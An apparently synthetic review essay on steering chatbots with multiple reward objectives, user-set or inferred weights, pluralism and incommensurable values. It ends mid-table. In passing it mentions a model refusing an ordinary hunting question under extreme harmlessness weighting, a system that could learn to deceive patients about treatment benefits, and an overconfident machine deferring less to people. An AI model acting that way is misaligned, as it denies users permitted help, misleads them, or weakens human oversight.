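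The target weights are also questionable, because a high score on an objective doesn't mean that the objective matters. A good pancake recipe is almost entirely harmless, so the formula could give harmlessness a large weight even though it doesn't matter for that prompt. The formula also depends on each reward model's arbitrary zero point. With τ = 1, a response that scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for honesty produces weights of 73% and 27%. Adding 2 to every honesty score doesn't change how responses compare with each other, but it changes the weights to 27% and 73%. ArmoRM's gate also sets weights by prompt, but it learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. PRO uses only the chosen response, so its weights can't reflect what the rater gave up.

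To support adaptive weights, Liu and colleagues also prove that any fixed set of weights incurs some loss when the optimal weights differ between prompts. They conclude that PRO's loss approaches zero with enough training data, but their theorem gives only a lower bound on it, so the loss could still be large. The theorem also assumes that each prompt has one optimal set of weights, which excludes cases where two people want different things from the same prompt.

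### Meta-Aligner

Meta-Aligner lets the reward weights and the language model adjust to each other during training. A small network proposes weights for each prompt, and the system adds a representation of them to the language model's final layer before it picks each word. Reward models score the language model's responses, and the language model learns to reproduce the top 70% given the proposed weights.

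The weight network then learns from two signals. One pulls its weights towards the softmax of the reward scores, as in PRO. The other favours weights that make the good responses more probable under the current model. Xu and colleagues describe these as weights that are easy for the model to interpret and use. This may make training steadier, but the weights then partly reflect what is easy for the model, which may not be what a user wants.

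The network sets the weights only during training, so users of the finished model still have to supply them. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3-0.6B on Reddit summaries and Qwen3-4B on dialogue, and report the main results as graphs rather than scores. On dialogue, Meta-Aligner's curves were outside those of rewarded soups, RiC and PARM for harmlessness against helpfulness and for helpfulness against humour. When the two objectives were different measures of summary quality, it did about as well as rewarded soups.

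One of their tests raises doubts about PRO's approach. When they replaced the learned weights with weights computed directly from the reward scores, the model did worse than with random weights. Liu and colleagues had found that training on PRO's predicted weights beat RiC, which draws its targets at random, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

The sample responses in *Meta-Aligner* also show why a label like "helpful" can mislead, since someone who turns up helpfulness might not expect a more confident claim. A user asks whether touring musicians are usually unfaithful. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model says they are more prone to affairs and cites an unnamed study. With equal weights, it says it lacks the evidence to confirm the claim.

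### Removing the question

MOPO, the method of Agnihotri and colleagues, needs no weights from the user. The developer picks a primary objective, such as helpfulness, and training maximises the chance that a response beats a comparison response on it while keeping every other objective above a minimum. Because estimates from a limited dataset can be too optimistic, MOPO applies the minimum to a deliberately pessimistic estimate.

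MOPO still uses weights implicitly. As in other constrained training, the multiplier that enforces each minimum acts as an objective weight, although here it applies to a response's chance of winning a comparison. The minimums and the training process therefore determine the weights, instead of the user choosing them directly.

Setting the minimum is difficult because nobody knows in advance what level the model can reach. MOPO resets it at regular intervals to a fraction β of an earlier version's score. If that version won 60% of harmlessness comparisons and β is 0.9, the new minimum is 54%. If the model then fell to 54%, the next minimum would be 48.6%. A relative minimum doesn't guarantee a fixed standard of safety, although Agnihotri and colleagues found that results were stable across different values of β.

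On Zephyr-7B with three objectives, MOPO's normalised rewards were 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humour and 0.17 for harmlessness. PARM, which takes weights from the user, scored 0.31, 0.17 and 0.23. PARM has the higher weighted score when harmlessness gets more than 52% of the weight and the rest is split evenly between helpfulness and humour. MOPO users can't set these weights, and changing the balance requires retraining with a different minimum, as the researchers did to draw MOPO's trade-off curve.

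MOPO's approach suits limits that apply to everyone, such as a maximum length. It is less suited to differences between people.

### Fitting weights to each person

In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose inferring a user's preferences from reactions such as facial expressions and tone of voice. The system starts with a default policy, watches the reaction to each response, and switches to another trained policy if the current one seems wrong. It thus does the reviewing that Hayes and colleagues assigned to the user. Harland and colleagues report no experiments, and they acknowledge that the approach depends on a model that can detect a mismatch and trace it to the right objective. That would be hard, since a frown might mean that an answer was too long, too blunt or bad news.

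Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, starts from explicit choices instead. The method, APA, learns a small set of reward components that everyone shares, along with a separate set of weights for each annotator n:

R_n(y) = w_n1 v₁(y) + … + w_nK v_K(y)

Training uses the Bradley–Terry model to fit the components and the weights together to the recorded choices. The weights can be negative, unlike ordinary objective weights, because some people dislike what others value. Once the components are fixed, adding a person requires fitting only that person's K weights. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to infer a user's weights.

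APA uses these personal reward models as a jury. A language model writes several candidate responses, each juror's model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As values change, developers recruit new annotators and fit their weights over the same components. Keeping annotators from earlier rounds makes the jury larger, but their weights may be out of date. If the jury keeps annotators from the last ω rounds, and the population's values move by at most δ per round, the older jurors add at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the gap between the jury and the current population, or 2δ for five rounds.

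Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with hand-set weights on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The fitted models matched the simulated people's rankings of new response pairs 91%, 86% and 90% of the time, respectively. This is an easy test, because the simulated people cared only about the six components that the method used. Real people may care about something that no component captures, and their answers would then distort the fitted weights.

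The voting results depend on who sits on the jury. Juries of 30 from a single century picked the same winner under all four voting rules in seven of nine cases, while mixed juries did so in one of three. On marriage, the mixed jury most often picked the 16th-century jury's favourite under plurality voting (which counts first choices) and instant-runoff voting (which repeatedly eliminates the weakest option). It most often picked the 20th-century jury's favourite under the Borda count and Copeland's method (which counts head-to-head wins). The voting rules split the same way on gender equality. Fitting each person's weights accurately therefore doesn't determine what a group should get.

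### Effort saved and control lost

One reason to infer weights is that few people want to set percentages before asking a question, and the research on ranges suggests that many would set them badly. Choosing between responses ten times is easier than listing numbers, and the choices show how the person judges actual text. Predicted weights can also change with the prompt, unlike a fixed slider.

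A choice doesn't show why someone made it. If a person reads answers on a phone during a commute and keeps picking the shorter one, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to those choices will put a large weight on brevity. When the same person later asks how to come off sleeping tablets, the system may leave out part of the tapering schedule, although they never decided that brevity mattered more than completeness. A weight the user states can also be a poor guide, but the user knows about it and can change it. In APA, the components learned from data may have no clear meaning, so even users who could see their own weights might not be able to correct them.

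Errors in the inferred weights can also go unnoticed. Harland and colleagues point out that users adapt to a system as they learn how it behaves, and that its corrections lag behind. If the system infers that someone wants brief answers and offers only brief ones, the person's later choices will be between responses of similar length. Those choices contain almost no information about the weight on brevity, so an early error could last indefinitely. Occasionally offering a longer answer would help detect the error, as would showing the user the inferred balance with examples and asking whether it is right.

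None of these papers asked people to judge whether the inferred or predicted weights were their own. PRO relied on GPT-4o and reward models, Meta-Aligner and MOPO on reward models, and APA on simulated annotators. A direct test would collect stated weights and choices from the same people, generate responses from each, and have those people compare the responses blind. Researchers should also ask them again after they have had time to reflect, since a preference they would then reject is a poor target even if predicted accurately.

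## What developers still decide when users set the weights

Objective weights multiply scores that a developer has already defined, whether a user states the weights or a system infers them. Supporters of adjustable models argue that users still gain control over the balance between those scores.

### The case for choosing afterwards

Rame and colleagues argue that fixing the trade-off before training makes engineers responsible for a value judgement on everyone's behalf and makes the result harder to explain. They say existing methods aim at a consensus user, which puts some principles ahead of others and can represent marginalised groups unfairly. They expect choosing after training, as rewarded soups allows, to be better informed, more transparent and fairer. They cite earlier work for these benefits, but their own experiments measured reward scores, not whether people understood the trade-offs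 or found them fair.

On the question about sleeping tablets, 60 raters preferred the full schedule and 40 preferred the warning, so a model that always gives the same answer disappoints at least 40 of them. If users can choose between two settings, all 100 can have the answer they prefer. The answer mainly affects the person who asked, so nobody has to settle which group is right.

Stated weights are also easier to dispute. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, observe that developers often trade helpfulness against harmlessness implicitly, through their mix of training data. A stated weight, such as 70%, gives critics a specific figure to object to and makes it easier for them to propose a different balance.

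*Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that people must be able to adjust a large model at inference time, when it is answering questions, because developers can't retrain it for every set of preferences. The paper also separates objectives that people may trade off from constraints that should stay non-negotiable. Someone has to sort values into those two groups, which is one of several decisions that users can't make by setting weights.

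### Objectives, raters and scales

The developer decides which objectives exist. A user of a model trained on HelpSteer's five attributes could ask for more correctness or less verbosity, but could not use the weights to ask for fewer stereotypes. Sorensen's group points out that any selection of adjustable attributes can be subjective or arbitrary, and that broad attributes can oversimplify the views they are meant to represent.

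The number of objectives a developer offers also changes the effect of a user's weights. Suppose a user weights helpfulness and harmlessness equally. If the developer splits harmlessness into legal risk and offensiveness, weighting every objective equally reduces the weight on helpfulness from a half to a third. If the two new scores nearly always agree, harmlessness now has about two-thirds of the weight. Users can read the names of the objectives on offer, but they have to notice for themselves what is missing.

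Developers also decide whose judgments define each score. Suppose someone asks whether a 17-year-old may have wine at a family dinner, and the response explains how to serve a small glass. Raters in one country give it 0.9 for harmlessness, and an equal number in another give it 0.3. A reward model trained on squared error will predict 0.6. If a user in the second country raises the weight on harmlessness, that 0.6 counts for more, although people around them would have given the response 0.3. Users can change how much the harmlessness score counts, but the developer chooses the raters who define harm, and users can't tell from the label "harmlessness" whose judgments it reflects.

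Developers also choose which of the ratings to use. Tsoi and Dönmez trained their models twice, once with training examples limited to 2,048 tokens and once with a limit of 512, which excluded far more of the data. With the shorter limit, the joint gains in helpfulness and correctness were weaker and less consistent, but brevity and helpfulness improved together at one weight instead of none. The length limit, which users would not see, therefore affected which combinations were available to them.

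How to scale the reward scores is probably the developer's least visible decision. Suppose a user saves a setting of 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness, and the developer later replaces the harmlessness reward model with one whose scores are twice as spread out. Unless the developer renormalises the scores, the saved setting now acts like 0.7 to 0.6, or about 54% to 46%, even though the user's values haven't changed. Scaling matters more when users choose their own weights, because the effect of every saved setting changes, whereas with one fixed trade-off the developer can check the overall result.

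### Ranges and defaults in ChatGPT

When users can set the weights, developers must decide what range to allow, a decision they don't face with a fixed trade-off. Extreme weights can make a model harmful or useless, as with the model that refused an ordinary question about hunting when harmlessness had all the weight. A developer might therefore limit each objective to between 20% and 80% of the weight, but this would also stop a pharmacologist from choosing 95% helpfulness.

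Developers also decide whether the range users can adjust includes safety. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) proposes adapting a model to different safety requirements at inference time, so that it doesn't need retraining whenever its principles change. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) instead describes training that can put safety first and helpfulness second. It strongly recommends that developers define that order carefully and check whether it reflects what they intended.

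ChatGPT, for example, gives users a limited range of choices. In December 2025, OpenAI added controls called Characteristics (Engadget, *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, 2025). Users can choose "more", "less" or "default" for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji. The 81 possible combinations change ChatGPT's style, but not how cautious or accurate it is.

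OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says that its controls for traits such as warmth offer "the same capabilities" with a different "vibe". The page does not explain how the controls work, and OpenAI has not described them as reward weighting. According to *OpenAI walks a tricky tightrope with GPT-5.1's eight new personalities*, the separate personality presets, such as Professional and Quirky, add different instructions to the system prompt, the text a model reads before each response. Characteristics may work the same way. If so, choosing "more" warmth is closer to asking for it in a sentence than to changing an objective weight. Either way, the same questions arise about who sets the range and the default.

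OpenAI's sample answers also suggest that adjusting warmth can have side effects. In the example about job interview tips, the less warm answer mentions researching the company and confirming the logistics, while the warmer one leaves both out. The guidance for less warmth includes keeping the same length and completeness, but the guidance for more warmth does not. These short illustrations don't establish that warmer answers are less complete in use, but a user who wanted kinder wording might be surprised to lose advice.

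OpenAI decided how much control to offer when it set a three-step range. A reviewer in TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe* would have preferred sliders. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, Fidji Simo, who led its applications business, wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that the company's research had found that many people prefer simple, guided control to too many settings. Heavier users could write custom instructions instead. The available controls also change. OpenAI had been experimenting with one for concise answers in November, but it wasn't among the four that Engadget listed in December.

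Anthropic made a similar decision about style in November 2024, when it added preset writing styles to its chatbot Claude, including formal, concise and explanatory ones, and let users create their own from writing samples. These presets don't give users direct control over the balance between caution and detail.

The default matters most for people who never open the settings. Simo put ChatGPT's users at more than 800 million but gave no figure for how many change anything. If one in ten did, more than 720 million would still have the balance OpenAI picked. Research on other decisions suggests that defaults strongly influence what people end up with. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically. Participation rose sharply, and many employees kept the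 company's chosen contribution rate and fund, a combination few earlier hires had picked. Changing a chatbot's tone is easier and has an immediate effect, so more people may do it. Without usage figures from developers, it is hard to know how far the retirement result applies to chatbots.

Developers can also change the default. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.1, Along With Renamed and New Personalities* (2025) quotes OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.1 Instant was "now warmer by default". Anyone who hadn't changed a setting got a warmer assistant without asking for one. Because the "more" and "less" settings have no fixed scale, changing the default may also change what they produce. In this case, OpenAI still chooses a single trade-off for everyone except the users who change the default.

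Some decisions stay with developers. OpenAI's *The power of personalized AI* (2025) places customisation within "broad, common-sense boundaries" set by the company's usage policies. It also describes the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave, which directs ChatGPT to take an objective point of view by default. OpenAI published the guide so that people could tell whether a response they dislike is a bug or a deliberate choice. Publication lets users see and dispute OpenAI's decisions, though not make them, which is part of what Rame's group wanted.

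Responding to Simo's title, *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes* describes the presets as "more one size with an adjustable personality", which is a fair description of style controls. A model trained to follow objective weights could offer more. Depending on the weights, it could answer the same question about sleeping tablets with a schedule or a referral. Its developer would still choose the objectives, their scales, and the range and default for the weights.

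### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen's group distinguishes three ways a model could respond to disagreement, and individual settings address only one of them, even when their range is wide.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, either separately or combined in one response. A steerably pluralistic model gives a response that faithfully reflects a specified attribute or perspective, such as a value or a school of thought. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each response as often as a chosen population would.

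In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate the difference by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want to keep the current access. The Overton response sets out all three positions. A steerable model told to prioritise people with limited mobility explains and follows that priority. A distributional model, if asked repeatedly, gives the three answers in those proportions.

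Objective weights belong to the second kind. They set which priority a model follows, so the response reflects one balance. A user who sets weights doesn't learn that other residents want something else unless the response mentions it. Sorensen's group values Overton pluralism partly because considering several judgments encourages deliberation. Simo recognises a related risk in personalisation that "only reinforces your worldview". A developer could add coverage of other views as an objective, but a user could then turn its weight down.

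Individual settings would add up to a distribution matching the population only if everyone chose a setting that reflected their view. Suppose the default favours a broad expansion and 10% of residents, with the same mix of views as everyone else, change it to match their own. The chatbot would then favour broad expansion in 95% of its answers, exemptions in 3% and current access in 2%. Even if every resident chose, the match would come from their settings, so a model asked to predict a survey, with no user's setting to follow, would still need to know the population's views.

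Ordinary alignment may make it harder for a model to reflect how common different opinions are. Sorensen's group compared language models' answers with people's answers in international opinion surveys, using a distance that is zero when the two distributions match. For respondents in the United States, Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma model had a distance of 0.36 before alignment and 0.52 after it. Most of the other models they tested also moved further from people's answers, though one GPT-3 comparison went the other way. The researchers regard this as initial evidence. User-set weights would not correct such a shift, because they change the balance between objectives and contain no information about how common each opinion is.

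Weights cover only part of steerable pluralism as well. A user may want answers from the perspective of a particular religion or political tradition, and that perspective may disagree with the developer's reward model about what counts as helpful. Sorensen's group also defines steering towards a set of trade-off functions. For each function f, such as one weighted sum, the model steered to f must satisfy

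f(M_f) ≥ f(M_f′)

for every other function f′ on the list. In words, the model set for one balance must score at least as well on that balance as the same model set for another. A model that ignores every setting passes this test, because the two sides are equal. The researchers' proposed benchmark adds up these scores, so, like the mean inner product, it can rate such a model highly.

Wu and Bodhwani stress that a changed response isn't evidence of faithful steering, and that predicting one user's preferences accurately doesn't show that a system represents disagreement in a population. They sorted 29 papers by the kind of pluralism studied and the people used as a reference, counting a paper more than once if it covered several combinations. Of the 38 resulting entries, 16 concerned steerable pluralism, 18 distributional and four Overton. Their criteria excluded work on single individuals,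 so these figures don't measure the amount of research on personal settings.

### Effects on other people

In the sleeping-tablet example, different answers for different users are acceptable because each answer mainly affects the person who asked. But answers often have significant effects on other people. Suppose a landlord with helpfulness set to 90% asks a chatbot for a letter persuading a tenant to leave before the lease ends. The tenant may use the same chatbot with harmlessness set to 90%, but that setting doesn't affect the letter because it applies only to the tenant's own conversations.

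Adding an objective for other people's interests doesn't solve the problem if the landlord controls its weight, because the landlord could set it to zero. If the developer fixes the weight instead, the tenant gains some protection, but the developer rather than the landlord decides how much tenants' interests count.

A system could consult everyone affected. Voting among fitted reward models does something like this, and Sorensen's group describes a more general version in which a welfare function combines the benefits to each person. With benefits u₁, …, u_n, one family of such functions is

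W = [average of u_i^(1 − α)]^(1/(1 − α))

where α controls how much the function penalises inequality. At α = 0 it is the ordinary average. As α grows without limit, it approaches the benefit to the worst-off person. At α = 1, where the formula breaks down, the group uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the n benefits and takes the nth root.

Suppose a forceful letter is worth 0.9 to the landlord and 0.1 to the tenant, and a polite one that mentions the tenant's right to stay is worth 0.5 and 0.4. The average benefit is higher for the forceful letter (0.50 against 0.45), but the geometric mean is higher for the polite one (0.45 against 0.30), and so is the benefit to the worse-off person (0.4 against 0.1). Someone therefore has to choose α, and also decide who is affected and how to compare one person's benefit with another's. These choices can't be left to any one individual's settings,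 because the conflict is about how much each individual should count.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) analyses such conflicts using the economics of delegation, in which a principal gives a task to an agent. A chatbot conversation can have several principals, including the user, the company and people affected by the result. LaCroix argues that an accurate and transparent system can still be misaligned if it serves one group's goals at the expense of another's. Different sources of misalignment can also make one another worse, as in predictive policing, where biased arrest records conceal gaps in what developers, the police and the people in the data know, and the communities most affected have the least opportunity to correct the model.

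LaCroix concludes that alignment is a governance problem, and that institutions must decide how to set objectives, evaluate systems and let affected communities contest the results. The landlord's letter supports the central point, since better steering would only bring the letter closer to what the landlord wants. The argument leaves open which institution should decide and what it should do when communities disagree, so a developer who accepts it still needs a rule for handling requests like the landlord's.

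### A fixed floor under adjustable weights

One answer is to let users adjust the balance between objectives, subject to minimum requirements that nobody can change. The position paper on inference-time control takes this approach, separating tradable objectives from non-negotiable constraints. If the constraints are expressed as minimum scores, the system considers only the responses that meet them and chooses the one with the highest weighted sum, using the user's weights.

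For the sleeping-tablet question, the schedule scored (1, 0) for helpfulness and harmlessness, the warning (0, 1) and the general advice (0.4, 0.4). Without a minimum harmlessness score, a helpfulness weight above 0.5 selects the schedule. If the developer sets the minimum at 0.4, the schedule is excluded, and the user gets the warning when the helpfulness weight is below 0.6 and the general advice when it is above 0.6. If the developer raises the minimum to 0.5, only the warning remains and the user's setting has no effect.

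Kazeev and Phan (2026) give the most detailed proposal in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. They make competence the objective and treat factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints. A model can decline a request when no response meets all the constraints. They argue that it must not give up honesty for a better outcome, because a system judged only by outcomes could learn to deceive people for their own good, for example by overstating a treatment's benefits so that patients keep taking it.

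Kazeev and Phan then sort differences between people into three tiers. The model should adapt surface matters, such as language, formality and dietary assumptions, to the user. It should also adapt on legitimate trade-offs, such as growth against conservation, and here Kazeev and Phan favour presenting the range of reasonable views. Users should not be able to choose values that violate the floor. A model could help write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial, and it should not help someone arrange a bribe, even where bribery is common.

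One objection to a floor is that whoever sets it will be influenced by their own culture. Kazeev and Phan accept that any defence of the floor belongs to a tradition, but reply that each item is judged by something other than popularity: accuracy by reality, competence by outcomes, honesty by the model's own estimates, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably. They add that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, so a democratic process doesn't guarantee good norms. Aligning a model with "aggregate preferences" also usually means aligning it with whichever annotators the budget covered.

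This reply works better for the factual parts of the floor, because whether a vaccine causes a disease doesn't depend on survey results. But Kazeev and Phan also want the floor to exclude values such as support for hitting children, and it is less clear that their four standards do that. By their figures, about 30% of adults worldwide consider physical punishment necessary, and it is lawful at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. An accurate model could report evidence that the practice harms children, but concluding that a parent's authority shouldn't outweigh that harm takes a further judgment about the child's interests, which an accuracy benchmark can't supply.

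The floor also gives limited protection to third parties. The landlord's letter could be competent, accurate, honest and lawful but still leave the tenant worse off. Kazeev and Phan say that separate safety boundaries would remain for lawful but harmful requests, but someone would have to set those boundaries too. They acknowledge that how strictly a model enforces integrity is a compromise with what users and institutions will accept, and that the borders between their tiers are open to dispute.

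They propose that developers publish each version of the floor with its reasons, so that affected communities, researchers and regulators can challenge these decisions. They see no need for a new institution, because public benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already determine much of the floor in practice. The people who design those benchmarks would then have considerable influence over what no user can change. The tenant would have a say only if a challenge could reach those designers and they had some reason to listen.

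## Whether weights can represent incommensurable values

Even a user who had full control over a chatbot's reward weights, knew what each response would lead to, and affected nobody else might find that no setting fits. Given two responses, a weighted sum always ranks one above the other or scores them equally, but sometimes neither result seems right to the person choosing. Philosophers call such options incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

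### The small-improvement test

When neither of two options is better, they may be equally good or they may be incommensurable. Philosophers tell these cases apart by asking whether a slight improvement to one option would make it better than the other. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz imagined someone who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist and who finds neither career better. If the careers were equally good, the same legal career with a slightly higher salary would be better than the musical one. But the person may still find neither better, in which case the original two careers were not equally good.

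The philosopher Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, sets out the reasoning in steps, where A+ is a slightly improved version of A:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good.

The conclusion follows because equally good options can replace each other in any comparison. If A and B were equally good, B could replace A in step 2. A+ would then be better than B, which contradicts step 3. Every step must use the same standard, such as how good a career is for this person. Otherwise, adding an irrelevant beach holiday could count as improving the legal career.

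The test also works for chatbot responses. A person coming off sleeping tablets might find neither the full schedule nor the warning to see a doctor better overall, and might still find neither better if the schedule were laid out more clearly.

### Berlin, Raz and Chang

Writers use "incommensurable" for different claims, and not all of them are a problem for a weighted sum. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin argued that people pursue many ends, that these ends conflict, and that no single scale ranks them all. His claim is about values, such as liberty and equality, and it doesn't make every choice between them hard. Passing a law that frees thousands of political prisoners but creates a trivial inequality is plainly better than not passing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* likewise notes that having several values doesn't by itself produce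 incommensurable options. So a reward vector can score helpfulness and harmlessness separately and still allow a complete ranking of responses.

Raz uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably to mean that no ranking holds between two options, such as two careers. He thinks choosing between them can still be rational, because there are good reasons for each career and the person may simply take the one they want. He also argues that some incommensurability is part of what certain relationships are. Many people would be indignant at an offer of money to leave their spouse for a month. On Raz's account, they refuse to compare companionship with money, rather than judging it to be worth more than the sum offered. He holds that someone who is willing to compare them isn't capable of that kind of companionship. If he is right, it is a mistake to ask people who refuse the comparison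 for an exchange rate, whatever number they give.

Chang uses "incommensurable" differently, to mean that no common unit measures two things. Nobody can say how many slices of apple pie equal a lifetime's achievement, but the achievement is obviously better, so the lack of a common unit doesn't make a choice hard. In her view, the options in a hard choice are comparable but on a par, which is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

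Ruth Chang explains parity by asking two things about the difference between a pair of options: whether it favours one of them, and whether it has any size. If one option is better, the difference favours it and has some size. If the options are equal, the difference favours neither and has no size. Lemon sorbet and apple pie can be about as delicious as each other while tasting nothing alike, so their difference has a size but favours neither, and they are on a par.

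Chang's case for calling such options comparable uses Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are so different that calling them equally creative seems wrong. Chang imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, with each slightly less creative than the one before. The last is clearly less creative than Mozart, so those two are comparable. Chang thinks that one small step up the line can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor, including Michelangelo. Critics reply that this resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap, although removing enough of them does.

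The dispute between Raz and Chang matters for what a person should do in a hard choice, but less for the arithmetic, because a weighted sum cannot represent either incomparable options or options on a par.

### What a weighted sum presupposes

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025, revised 2026), Kangyu Wang argues that AI systems designed as optimisers can't recognise incommensurable options. He objects that a weighted sum gives every response a number, so each response must be better than, worse than or equal to any other. Decision theorists call this property completeness, and incommensurable options are exactly the pairs that violate it.

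A weighted sum also gives the wrong result on the small-improvement test. If two responses have the same total, raising either one's score on an objective with a positive weight always breaks the tie. More accurate reward models or better-chosen weights wouldn't change this, because any rule that reduces the scores to a single number has the same property. Strict priority between objectives also ranks every pair.

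Wang argues that a Pareto front can't identify hard choices, even though it doesn't force a ranking. Suppose the options are preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each is better on one objective (lives saved or pleasure from eating), so both are on the front, although nobody would find the choice hard. One shopper may be indifferent between a bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges and a bundle of 1 apple and 7 oranges, while another finds the two incommensurable. Both bundles are on the front for both shoppers. Two options on a front may therefore be clearly ranked, equal or incommensurable.

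Wang acknowledges that Pareto methods aren't meant to pick a single best option. He describes a US study of liver transplants in which researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules, plotted deaths against regional inequality, and left the choice to policymakers. In such cases people can recognise a hard choice even though the algorithm can't detect one. A chatbot works similarly if it shows a user several responses and lets them pick, but not if it uses a saved weight to select one response, because the user never compares that response with another.

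Wang thinks it matters whether a machine recognises hard choices mainly because the right weights may not exist. If every ethics expert agreed, with full certainty, on which values count and that no exact ratio between efficiency and fairness is correct, a system that needs one ratio still couldn't follow them. He adds that people may distrust an agent that never finds anything hard. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, and we would think less of the student if he had found the choice easy. But Wang points out that ordinary software has never recognised hard choices and people have used it contentedly for decades, so the inability isn't a fault in itself. It matters more as systems take on wider decisions with less supervision.

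### Language models as advisers

Wang warns that his argument doesn't apply directly to language models. A chatbot asked whether to visit Lisbon or Barcelona predicts text and can explain sensibly why the choice is hard, but it isn't choosing its own holiday by weighing weather against budget. His main examples are therefore systems that make choices themselves, such as the planner in a self-driving car, which picks the path with the lowest weighted cost.

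Even so, he doubts that language models can identify incommensurable options. Most studies of how models make decisions assume that a model either prefers one option or is indifferent. A model's uncertainty about its next word doesn't show that a choice is hard, because the model can also be evenly split out of ignorance or because the options are equally good.

Suppose two responses have equal weighted sums and the reference model gives both equally often. At the penalised optimum, the trained model gives each half the time. This even split reflects equal scores, not indecision, because a small improvement to one response breaks the tie. If the improvement raises that response's total by 0.03 and β is 0.1, its share rises to about 57%.

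Wang's argument applies more to how adjustable chatbots are trained than to what they tell users. He notes that developers settle the trade-offs between objectives during training, with a combined reward that ranks every pair of answers. This reward never treats two answers as incommensurable, though a chatbot trained with it can still tell a user that a choice is hard if raters rewarded such answers.

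### Choices that hide the absence of a preference

The problem starts before anyone sets a weight, because reward models learn from recorded choices. Someone who picks Lisbon over another city may prefer it, may have found the cities incommensurable and picked arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard at first and come to prefer Lisbon after thinking it over. Wang points out that the record is the same in all three cases.

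Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list completeness among the questionable assumptions behind reward functions. They suggest representing preferences with several utilities, with intervals instead of exact values, or with partial orders, which leave some pairs unranked. They also argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that learning a reward suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. For a general assistant, they propose aligning the system with standards for a good assistant, negotiated by everyone with a stake in it. Wang objects that such standards can conflict in the same way. For example, an assistant's role may call for both candour and kindness, with no exact rate of exchange between them.

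Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that forced choices can also make people look irrational. An annotator who finds two responses incomparable can't report this, and may pick the other response when shown the same pair again. A system that assumes complete preferences will take the reversal as a failure of rationality. In the paper's setting, a machine that is too certain of what people want has less reason to defer to them if it takes them to be irrational. Benavoli et al. conclude that learning methods must allow for incomplete preferences.

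An invented example shows the effect on the scores. An annotator compares the sleeping-tablet schedule, an improved version of it, and the warning to see a doctor, judging each pair ten times. The annotator nearly always prefers the improved schedule to the original, but finds the warning incommensurable with both, so picks arbitrarily in any pair that includes it. The last column gives the predictions of the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model.

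| Comparison | Annotator's choices | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Improved schedule over original schedule | 90% | 76% |
| Improved schedule over warning | 50% | 64% |
| Original schedule over warning | 50% | 36% |

No single score per response can match the annotator's choices. If both schedules had the same score as the warning, they would have the same score as each other. The model instead gives the warning a score between theirs, so training would favour the warning over the original schedule, a preference the annotator doesn't have.

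An obvious remedy is to give annotators an "incommensurable" option beside "equal". Wang considers this but doubts that it would work on a large scale. Annotators would have to distinguish incommensurable pairs from equal ones and from pairs they are unsure about, which takes careful conceptual work. Trained experts could do it, but a small group of them wouldn't represent the public.

Developers could instead run the small-improvement test by asking annotators to choose between two responses, improving one slightly, and asking again. Annotators wouldn't need to know the test's purpose, but each pair would require several judgments. People also compare similar things more easily than dissimilar ones, so the pattern in the table could come from an annotator who slightly prefers either the schedule or the warning but can't reliably detect that preference. Even so, a dataset that recorded such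 patterns would contain more information than one that forces a choice or, as *HelpSteer2-Preference* does, discards near-ties.

### A range of permissible weights

A system can represent incommensurable options if it uses a set of weights instead of one. It ranks one response above another only when every weight in the set agrees. Suppose that P scores 0.8 on the first objective and 0.3 on the second, that Q scores 0.4 and 0.8, and that any weight w from 0.45 to 0.65 on the first objective is permissible. P has the higher total when

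0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) > 0.4w + 0.8(1 − w)

which simplifies to w > 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556. Some permissible weights are above this threshold and others below it, so the system leaves P and Q unranked.

If P's first score rises to 0.85, the threshold falls to 0.5/0.95, or about 0.526, which is still inside the range. The improved P scores higher than the original at every permissible weight but remains unranked against Q, so the pair passes the small-improvement test for incommensurability. The totals show what would happen with a single weight instead.

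| Weight on the first objective | P | P, improved | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
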